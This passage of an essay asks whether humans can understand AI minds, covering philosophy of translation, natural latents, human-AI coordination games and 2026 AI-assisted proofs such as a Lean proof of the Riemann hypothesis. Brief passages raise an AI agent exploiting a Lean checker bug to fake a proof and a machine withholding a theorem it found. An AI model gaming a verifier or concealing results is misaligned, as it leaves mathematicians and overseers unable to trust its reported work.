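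Freudenthal next teaches human behavior through short radio plays. Ha asks Hi to solve an equation, Hi answers, and Ha says "right" or "wrong". Eventually the characters make promises, play games and tell each other what they want. Freudenthal calls this part the most difficult in the language so far. He needed several hundred pages to teach about two hundred words, not counting the mathematical and logical ones.

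*Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* (Bassi 1992) discusses an exchange from Lincos, the language Freudenthal designed for communicating with extraterrestrials. Ha asks what x is if 4x = 10. Hb replies that it is 10/4, and Ha disapproves. The answer is correct, but Hb was supposed to reduce the fraction to 5/2. A listener who knew all of mathematics couldn't have deduced this, because it is a fact about what Ha wants. Bassi notes that the listeners would need mental states and experience of communication much like ours, and Freudenthal assumes from the start that their mental faculties resemble those of people. Lincos is therefore a plan for talking to human-like listeners, and it leaves open whether anyone could teach its later chapters to a different kind of mind.

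Minsky thought sparseness would support Freudenthal's constructions, including the social ones, but he said it must fail at some point because complicated things can vary in many ways. He warned against relying on intuition to find that point. For example, standing on two legs seems simple to people only because a lot of machinery in the brain takes care of it.

If he is right, mathematics is what unlike minds can share most easily. Benson-Tilsen would probably agree, since he makes an exception for proof. People might then understand the theorems of a machine built to do mathematics but not its aims. They could follow each step of a proof without knowing why the machine had picked that theorem, or whether it had found another one and withheld it. Minsky expects every intelligence to have the concept of a goal, but knowing that a machine has goals doesn't tell people what those goals are.

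### The lion, the bat and the untranslatable language

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it. Just before this, he describes a traveler who has learned the language of a country with very strange traditions and still doesn't understand the people. Wittgenstein adds that this isn't because the traveler doesn't know what they are saying to themselves. The philosopher Steven Burns takes the lion to be a similar case. What it said would depend on practices we don't share, and it would take years to build up enough common ground. Others often take Wittgenstein to mean that the lion's inner life is hidden from us. On Burns's reading, an AI that speaks excellent English could still be hard to understand, but people might come to understand it better by living with it.

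In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) is more pessimistic about whether people can know what another creature's experience is like. Bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, and he argues that people can't imagine what this is like for the bat. They can at most imagine what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does. He thinks you can know what a creature's experience is like only if you are similar enough to take up its point of view. But he doesn't apply this limit to everything about the creature. A Martian who couldn't see could still understand lightning as a physical event, and intelligent bats might learn more about the human brain than people ever will. A zoologist can find out that a bat is hunting moths without knowing how sonar feels, so Nagel's argument gives little support to the idea that people could never work out a machine's aims.

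In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974), Donald Davidson doubts that a totally foreign way of thinking is a coherent idea. He asks what could show that a creature had a language nobody could translate into ours. To treat its noises as speech, we have to suppose that it believes and intends particular things. We can't find out what those are without translating some of what it says, so if we can translate none of it, we have no reason to call it speech.

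It doesn't help to imagine that we can translate Saturnian into English and a Saturnian can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. We would have to know that the Saturnian was translating, and if he told us so, we might wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian.

Davidson thinks partial failures of understanding make sense only against a background of success. If a friend with good eyesight points to a ketch and calls it a yawl, you conclude he uses the word differently, because you assume he sees the same boat. Interpreting anyone requires many such assumptions. If we don't assume other people are right about most things, we can't work out what they mean, so we can't discover that they are wrong about anything.

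This is a good argument against the idea of a fluent speaker whose thoughts are all beyond our understanding, but it is less reassuring about machines. Davidson treats a failure to translate as evidence that there is no language to translate, and he denies that animals without language have beliefs or desires in the full sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. AlphaZero has no language either, so by his standard it has no thoughts for people to misunderstand, but its opponents would still like to know why it makes its moves.

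In a 1986 book, Nagel replied to Davidson by imagining people whose mental age stayed at nine all their lives, and who could never grasp some of the things other adults know. He suggested that there might be beings who understand things we never could, just as we understand things these people never could. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds this unconvincing because it only explains why Nagel's view is intuitive, and doesn't address the reasons Davidson and others have for rejecting it. Edward offers a different example. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign, and the winner explains that he could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child understands every concept in the explanation, but can't follow it and never will.

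Edward's example seems the most relevant of these to superintelligence. In it, people could translate everything the machine told them, as Davidson holds, but they would still fail to understand it. The reasoning would be too long or complex for them to follow, and a machine that thought like a human could cause the same problem by thinking further ahead.

### When does one mind's concept appear in another's?

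The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to find out mathematically when translation must be possible. Their work belongs to a program on natural abstractions, which Wentworth discussed in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly that the structure of the world will lead many different kinds of mind to the same concepts. For example, the temperature of a hot bath is useful to know whether or not you have a human brain.

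Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a difficulty that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have nothing in common inside. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks of a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain the data, like the bias of Alice's die. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's model also contains her latent.

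Call two things they both observe X₁ and X₂, and call the latent Λ. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. It is 0 if you know the answer and 1 if there are two equally likely answers. The small number ε is the error you allow. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

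Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. You don't know the bias, and you think any value is equally likely. If the first batch has 700 heads, you will expect about 700 in the second. But if you already knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first batch would not change what you expect from the second. The bias therefore mediates between the batches. It is also approximately redundant, because you can estimate it to within about three percentage points from either batch alone. These two properties make the bias approximately a natural latent.

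Other ways of summarizing the flips meet only one of the conditions:

| What you keep track of | Does it mediate between the batches? | Can you get it from either batch alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Yes, approximately |
| Whether most flips are heads | No | Yes, nearly always |
| Every flip in the first batch, in order | Yes | No, only from the first |

Knowing that most flips are heads doesn't mediate between the two batches, because you would still expect about 700 heads in the second batch after seeing 700 in the first, and about 900 after seeing 900. The full record of the first batch does mediate, but only trivially, since someone who has it can learn nothing more from looking at the first batch again.

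Now suppose that Alice's latent is the bias, while Bob's is that full record. Bob may never have thought about bias, but Alice can find it by counting the heads in his record. The translation theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's if X₁ and X₂ are each enough to determine hers. In that case, Alice's latent is something X₁ and X₂ have in common, and Bob's latent must determine everything they have in common because it mediates between them.

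Wentworth and Lorell also prove that this condition is necessary. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice can be sure of working out her latent from his only if she could work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

The guarantee still holds with small errors. Seeing one batch of 1,000 flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether most flips in the other batch were heads, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in a batch.

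The theorem holds only if the two agents divide what they observe into the same two parts and give the same probabilities for them, and each agent's latent fully explains how the parts are related. The world also has to contain a natural latent, and often it doesn't. If each batch were a single flip, the bias would still fully explain how the batches are related, but you could learn very little about the bias from one flip. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity is certain to have the same value whichever part you compute it from, and also fully explains how the parts are related.

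The theorem's assumption of equal predictions is harder to defend for a superintelligence, which people want because it would foresee things they can't. The theorem doesn't cover those things, but it may still cover the many ordinary matters on which a person and a machine would make the same prediction.

The guarantee also applies in only one direction. Alice can find the bias in Bob's record, but she can't reconstruct the order of his flips from the bias. Similarly, people might find their own natural concepts inside a machine that also uses concepts they can't express. Even if a translation exists, Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents would still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

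They give some reasons to expect different minds to settle on natural latents without anyone arranging it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that fully connects the two parts, so a mind with limited room for passing information along has a reason to use it. It also contains everything you could learn from either part alone, which suits a mind that can't rely on any single observation. They offer this as an intuition and haven't proved it, but they also cite evidence that minds converge this way in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might refer to, and researchers have measured similar convergence between neural networks.

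If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the claim that a pure problem-solver would lack human concepts, at least where the problem-solver deals with the same world as people. It implies much less about aims, since a doctor and a poisoner can share the same concept of a lethal dose but have different aims. In Byrnes's terms, natural latents belong to the world model that the learning subsystem builds, while a machine's aims depend on its rewards.

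## Do people work well with machines that learned without human examples?

People can share concepts with a machine and still work badly with it, just as two cooks who both know what a pot is can reach for it at the same moment. Researchers study this with cooperative games. They train one system on examples of human play and another only by practice with copies of itself, then ask people to play with both. The systems are ordinary neural networks or hand-written programs, none designed to resemble a brain, so the experiments test whether human examples help, not whether brain-like architecture does. They are relevant to Yamakawa's fourth premise, that a pure problem-solver would lack the ways of thinking people share, but hardly at all to his third.

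Most of the experiments are old and used small networks, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do today. But they isolate the effect of human examples, which is hard to do with an LLM because it learns from human text from the start.

### Two signals that would do equally well

Suppose two players have to find a prize behind the left or right door. One player, the sender, sees where the prize is and flashes a red or blue light. The other, the receiver, sees only the light and picks a door. Red could mean left and blue right, or the other way round, and both codes work perfectly.

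Two networks that practice together settle on a code by chance. If the receiver happens to start out going left slightly more often after red than after blue, the sender wins slightly more often by flashing red for left. Reinforcement learning makes that choice more common, which gives the receiver more reason to go left after red, until eventually they never miss. But a second pair, practicing separately, may settle on the opposite code. A sender from one pair and a receiver from the other will win every round or lose every round, depending on whether their codes match. On average they do no better than if the receiver ignored the light. With ten such choices in a game, two separately trained players would agree on all of them about one time in a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

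In the card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and help each other with a limited supply of hints about color or number. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning agents from separate training runs, and they scored only slightly above zero, though such agents could score over 20 of the 25 points with copies of themselves. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) mention Hanabi networks that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

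Self-play produced champions at chess and Go despite its private conventions, because an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the machine. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two decision trees. In the competitive one, a machine that plans for the worst expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the machine chooses a branch worth 8 points if its partner makes the best move, but gets 1 when the partner doesn't.

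### Cooking with a headstrong partner

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, about 16 games in each, and trained a network to imitate the players. A second network practiced with this imitator as its partner. Other networks practiced only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar networks.

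Sixty people recruited online each played with one type of partner. The network that had practiced with the imitation human scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Sometimes a person paired with it did better than two people together.

The self-play networks had habits that people didn't share. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their play relied on everyone going clockwise at some stages of the work and anticlockwise at others, and they kept colliding with a person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other.

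The difference was smaller with real people than with a computer model of a person. Carroll and colleagues guess that people worked out the machine's habits and adjusted, which the model couldn't do. If so, people can learn to predict a machine with private conventions, but they are the ones who adapt.

### One machine among six people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for territory on a map of Europe and need temporary allies to make progress. In the version most researchers used, players can't send messages. Everyone reveals their orders at once, and an ally's support counts only if it exactly matches the attack. Who attacks and who supports is therefore a convention, like the meaning of the light.

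*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned the game Diplomacy without human data. DORA beat top players in a two-player version, where there is nobody to cooperate with, taking 78% of the points after a correction for luck. In the full seven-player game, it was strong among copies of itself but mediocre among copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each. One DORA among six SearchBots averaged 11%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1%.

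Two separately trained DORAs also played badly with each other. One DORA among six copies of the other averaged between 3% and 8%. They had the same design and training method but learned to play differently. This casts some doubt on the idea that a design modeled on the brain would be enough to make a machine think as people do, although DORA is too unlike a brain to settle the question.

The following year, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept a learner close to human play. They first trained a network to imitate human games. Call its probabilities for each possible set of orders τ and the learner's own probabilities π. The learner then maximizes

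expected score − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

D measures how far the learner departs from human play, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing. For a single decision, the best solution is to choose each option with probability proportional to τ × exp(value / λ).

Suppose people choose option A 90% of the time and option B 10% of the time, although B is worth slightly more (0.52 against 0.50). The learner would choose B 12% of the time with λ = 0.1, 45% of the time with λ = 0.01, and almost always with λ = 0.001.

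The resulting program, Diplodocus, practiced in games where λ varied, so it prepared for players who followed human habits to different degrees. When choosing its own orders, it mostly used a very small λ, so it departed from those habits quite freely.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of it in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The tournament also included two other programs, DORA and BRBot. BRBot had learned the best reply to an imitation of human play.

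| Program | Use of human games | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stays close to human play in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but more loosely | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learns the best reply to an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Each program played only 50 games, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but the gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which, and all named a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Learning without human examples kept DORA from matching its superhuman two-player results when it played with people, but its 13% is still close to what an average player would get.

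### A good score with an unpopular partner

A game score doesn't measure how well people understand their partner. In 2021 a team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had 29 people play Hanabi with two partners. SmartBot follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, with a method meant to prevent private conventions. People's scores with the two did not differ significantly, but they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and said they understood it better. Three players reached 24 points out of 25 with Other-Play and still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. Experienced players rated Other-Play especially poorly.

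A larger study by members of the same team gave a more mixed picture of machines that learn without human examples. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight bots on 241 people. Each person played four games with one bot and four with another, then rated both as teammates on a scale from 0 to 35. Some of the highest ratings went to bots trained by off-belief learning, which uses no human games. At the first level of this method, a bot relies only on what the game directly reveals and infers nothing from its partner's reasons for giving a hint. At the second level, it assumes that its partner plays at the first level, and so on. This makes a hint such as "red" much less likely to acquire a secret meaning.

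Score again predicted popularity poorly. Excluding a bot that moved at random, which everyone disliked, the team's score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (a correlation of 0.20). Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. An increase of half a percentage point in how often a bot threw away a card it had enough information to identify as playable was associated with a rating about 4.5 points lower. Siu and colleagues could not test bots that imitate human players, because the bots' developers had not released them. The study shows that people can like a partner that learned without human examples, but not how such a partner would compare with one that learned from them.

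A machine can also be a poor partner because it is too strong. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) studied this with team versions of chess. In a well-known version, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses which move to make with it, so even a good plan fails if the partner can't find the next move. Ordinary top engines, which don't account for a partner, were inadequate partners for weaker players. The researchers built engines that allow for a weaker partner. These outperformed engines based on AlphaZero in the team games, although they were worse at ordinary chess. The weaker partners were also engines, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

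### Good partners with no human data

The strongest evidence that machines can do without human examples comes from the same cooking game that had seemed to show they need them. A DeepMind team suspected that self-play networks failed because their partners had all been alike (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*). Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages.

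1. Train 32 networks separately by self-play, each from a different random start, so that they settle on different conventions. Keep three copies of each: one from before any training, one from when it had half its final skill, and one from the end.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new network to do as well as it can with all of them. Since the partners can't change, the new network has to adapt to whichever one it meets.

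The unskilled copies were essential. A version that practiced only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7 dishes per game alongside a model of a human player, compared with 10.6 for the full method. With a partner that behaved at random, the figures were 1.0 and 8.6. Presumably a network trained only with experts doesn't learn how to respond when its partner stands still, which people often do in this game.

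The team then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with several kinds of partners. Pairs delivered more dishes when the partner was trained by Fictitious Co-Play than by self-play, in a population that trained together, or by Carroll's method of practicing with an imitation human. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play partner to each of the others, though the preference over the one trained with human data was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). One participant noticed that some partners moved around people, while others got stuck until the person moved.

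For this comparison, Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of the data to build the imitation human that served as a practice partner. More data, or several different imitations, might have produced a stronger rival, and they suggest combining the two approaches. But their result refutes the claim that a machine needs human examples to work well with people, at least in a small kitchen with a fixed goal.

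### Human likeness or adaptability?

Carroll and colleagues had considered whether the imitation human helped only because its erratic behavior exposed the learner to more situations, and not because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but Strouse's experiment makes it much more plausible.

The game with the lights shows how the two advantages combine. Suppose that 80% of people use red for left, that everyone sticks to their own code, and that a machine plays ten rounds as the sender. If self-play gave it the majority's code, it wins all ten rounds with most people and none with the rest, an average of 8. If it has the other code, it averages 2. A machine that has practiced with both codes guesses in the first round, sees what the receiver does, and wins the remaining nine, for an average of 9.5. If it also starts with the code most people use, it averages 9.8. Human examples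 improve the first guess, and adapting to the receiver wins the later rounds, provided that there are few possibilities and early mistakes do little harm.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looked for the same distinction in people's actual play. Its agent learned from partners selected for having different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than they did on average with a human expert. People had more than one convention, so the agent's success didn't come from finding a single human one. The convention from ordinary self-play suited about half of the situations in which conventions made a difference, and the agent needed others for the rest.

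More recent work varies the surroundings as well as the partners. Carroll and colleagues had speculated that practice in many kitchens might force self-play to learn more general habits, and a 2025 study by Kunal Jha and colleagues found that it helped. But it doesn't eliminate private conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a game that rewards two players only if both go to the same one of two goals. When the partner and the positions of the goals were both new, self-play in varied surroundings scored about half as much as a method that also varied the partners.

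Seventy-three people then played Overcooked with six kinds of AI partner. The new method scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable. It had never practiced in the two kitchens used in the test, although four of the other five had. Its network also learned to track how skilled its human partner was. With a skilled player it might drop an onion in the nearest pot and leave the player to add the next, while with a beginner it would complete a soup itself. None of the six had trained on human data, so the experiment can't show how much human examples would have added.

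A machine can adapt only to the kinds of difference it has practiced with, and all of Strouse's practice partners wanted the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, so every self-taught partner learns to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may start a tomato soup anyway, and an agent trained by Strouse's method then ruins it. The paper's remedy is to add practice partners with inefficient preferences, but someone first has to think of the preferences people might have. It would be easier to learn these from human examples or by asking people.

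### When the convention is a language

A machine can try both codes for a light, but it cannot try every possible language. Bakhtin and colleagues observed in their 2022 paper that an agent trained from scratch, with a free channel for messages, would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Networks do invent languages when a task requires them to cooperate, and these can differ from human languages in basic ways. For example, common words tend to be short in human languages. Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues reported in 2019 that when one network had to signal to another which of many items it had seen, it used the longest messages for the most common items. Long messages were easier for the receiving network to tell apart, and nothing in the game penalized length. When the researchers added a penalty, the messages for common items became shorter. Part of the difference from human language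 therefore came from the conditions of the game, though changing them made the messages no easier for a person to read.

LLMs start with human conventions, including language, and people can use them as partners in open-ended work. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements with either another person or an LLM-based agent. People working with an agent produced more per person and wrote better text, but pairs of people made better images. No self-taught agent could have taken part, because the partners had to discuss the work in English. The experiment is evidence that human examples are useful in practice, but it doesn't show that an LLM thinks like a person.

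People can also talk easily with a machine and still misjudge how it affects their work. In a 2025 experiment by the evaluation organization METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's models are far more capable, so the slowdown is out of date. The programmers' misjudgment is harder to blame on weak tools, since the programmers could talk to the tools in plain English and had just spent hours watching them work.

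## Can people follow the mathematics that AI produces?

People playing a kitchen game can see whether their partner has brought the onion, but it is harder for them to tell whether they have followed a partner's reasoning, especially if the partner knows the subject better. Mathematics makes this easier to study because a proof checker can establish that an argument is valid, so researchers only need to ask whether people can follow it. In the second half of 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove. Experts then had to read arguments they had been unable to find themselves, which is as close as anyone has come to the situation Yamakawa had in mind.

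### Knowing, checking and grasping

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Someone can know this simply because a teacher told them.

Readers can also check a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Suppose the rule holds for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and adding it gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the rule also holds for n + 1. It holds for n = 1, so it holds for every n. A reader can accept each step and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares.

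A picture shows why adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square number. To turn a square of n × n dots into the next larger square, you add a row, a column and a corner dot, which makes 2n + 1 dots. Someone who understands this can guess that a similar rule holds for cubes, and work out that the numbers to add are 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on.

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought that mathematicians' main job is to provide this kind of understanding. His essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) lists several ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object, and what you see of a curve under a stronger and stronger microscope. These ways of thinking agree, but a problem that is hard to solve using one may be easy using another.

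Thurston also noticed that an idea two specialists can share in a few minutes can take an hour to explain in a lecture and many pages to write up. This supports Yamakawa's premise that shared ways of thinking make communication easier. But the people at the lecture have the same kind of brain as the specialists, just not the same training.

Early in his career, Thurston himself got too far ahead of his readers. He quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to stay out of it, because they thought he was leaving little for others to prove. He blamed this partly on his papers, which assumed background that few people had. In his later work on three-dimensional shapes, he put more effort into teaching others to think about the subject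 as he did.

Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted mathematicians to label speculation clearly and keep it separate from proof. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, thought he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the written record. Proof checkers have since made reliability much easier to achieve, but they don't help people understand why a theorem is true.

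### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians encountered computer proofs that nobody could read long before 2026. The four-color theorem is that four colors are enough for any flat map if neighboring countries must differ. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to a finite set of configurations and having a computer check them, which no person could have done by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant checked in full. Thurston thought the original proof was controversial mainly because people still wanted to understand why four colors are enough, rather than because they doubted the proof was correct.

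The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof of 2016 is a more extreme case. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether you can color every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one color. You can for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to color 7,825 numbers, so they divided the problem into about a million cases and gave them to a program that searches for a way to meet a long list of yes-or-no conditions. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

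That program had no human proofs to imitate and no brain-based design, so it was a pure problem-solver. Every step it took is simple enough for a person to check, but the proof does not show why the coloring fails at 7,825 and not at some other number. There may be no reason short enough for anyone to grasp, in which case a brain-like AI could not have explained it either.

People write unreadable mathematics too. The classification of the finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and according to Fukui, no referee ever read all of it. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers claiming to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about sums of whole numbers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in 2018 that they thought no small change could repair, and Mochizuki replied that they had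 misread him. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but the mathematical community has not accepted the proof. If the gap is real, there may be no valid proof to follow. But having human brains has not been enough for Mochizuki and his readers to agree even on whether the argument works.

### The wave of 2026

In early December 2026, a writer called djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count of solved mathematical problems, on the forum LessWrong. Of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in mathematicians' papers, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

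A counterexample is often easier to follow than a proof, because a reader can test it directly. Djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So most of these AI results are arguments that someone has to read. Four of the best-known results reached readers in quite different forms.

| Result | Announced in 2026 | Form of the proof | What human readers had managed |
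|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | October 6 | A paper and a Lean proof | Experts had begun reading it, with help from AI |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Early November | A proof with a Lean certificate | Experts had understood it within the month |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note | By December 2, guides explained the outline but not the central estimate |
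| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | December 2 | A paper, with computer-checked main theorems | Little time to read it by December 5 |

### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, so the formula is off by about 130. The hypothesis implies that for any x above 2,657, the formula's error in counting the primes below x is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π), which is about 550 when x is a million. Computers had found no exception, but only a proof can rule one out for every x.

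Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had found a proof while working with Claude. He released it as 175,187 files of Lean code with a four-page note that did not explain the argument. According to Fukui, Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics surrounding the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him saying that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

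Checking the proof took about a day. Mathematicians usually take months to verify a major result, Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities describe how they checked this one in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. One of these, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by Andrew Sutherland of MIT.

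The communities had good reason to use more than one checker. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean that September to get a fake proof of the theorem accepted. The bug affected Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Other checkers don't share Lean's code, and two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the two, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had started to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid proving something. He had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

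Checking can also show an author what is missing from an argument. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, thought he had solved a well-known problem about magic squares. A reviewer declined to look for the error and suggested that he write the proof in Lean with the help of AI agents. At the last step, Lean required him to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had never proved it. Lean helped him because he already knew his argument, an advantage that someone starting with 17 million lines written by a machine does not have.

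### What readers have found in the Riemann proof

At a minute per line and eight hours a day, it would take about 99 years to read Alpöge's code. Much of that length turned out to be unnecessary. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* ("The Riemann proof's code has just been cut by 99.5%, to only 76,000 lines"), reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including much established theory that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers who deleted everything the theorem didn't use could shorten the code by only about 8%, and their version never compiled. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, which would take five months to read at the same pace, and the documented edition has about 300,000.

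Alpöge said the argument in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he suspected most of it was unnecessary. He also said he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway.

An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), summarizes the argument in three steps. The hypothesis is strictly a claim about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the error in the predicted number of primes up to x. If a zero had a real part of 0.6, its ripple would grow roughly like x^0.6, which is about 4,000 when x is a million. Under the hypothesis, the real part is always 1/2 (apart from some well-understood zeros), so the ripples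 grow only like √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

1. The proof constructs certain sums over the primes and shows that they stay below a limit only slightly larger than √x, throughout long stretches of numbers as far out as you like.
2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push one of these sums over the limit, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other around 1/2, so there is none with a real part below 1/2 either.

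The second and third steps use methods that number theorists understand well. The difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √x constructions called theta lifts and several other advanced theories.

With help from three AI systems, Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a reading guide to the proof. He posted 164 pages the day after the announcement and expanded the guide to 265 pages the next day. Rubinstein (2026) says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide reduces the central estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that also leaves the main arithmetic bound unproved. After twelve days, people could explain how the proof ends but still had to rely on Lean for its hardest part.

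Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist quoted by McBurnett, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, expects it will be years before this changes. He writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

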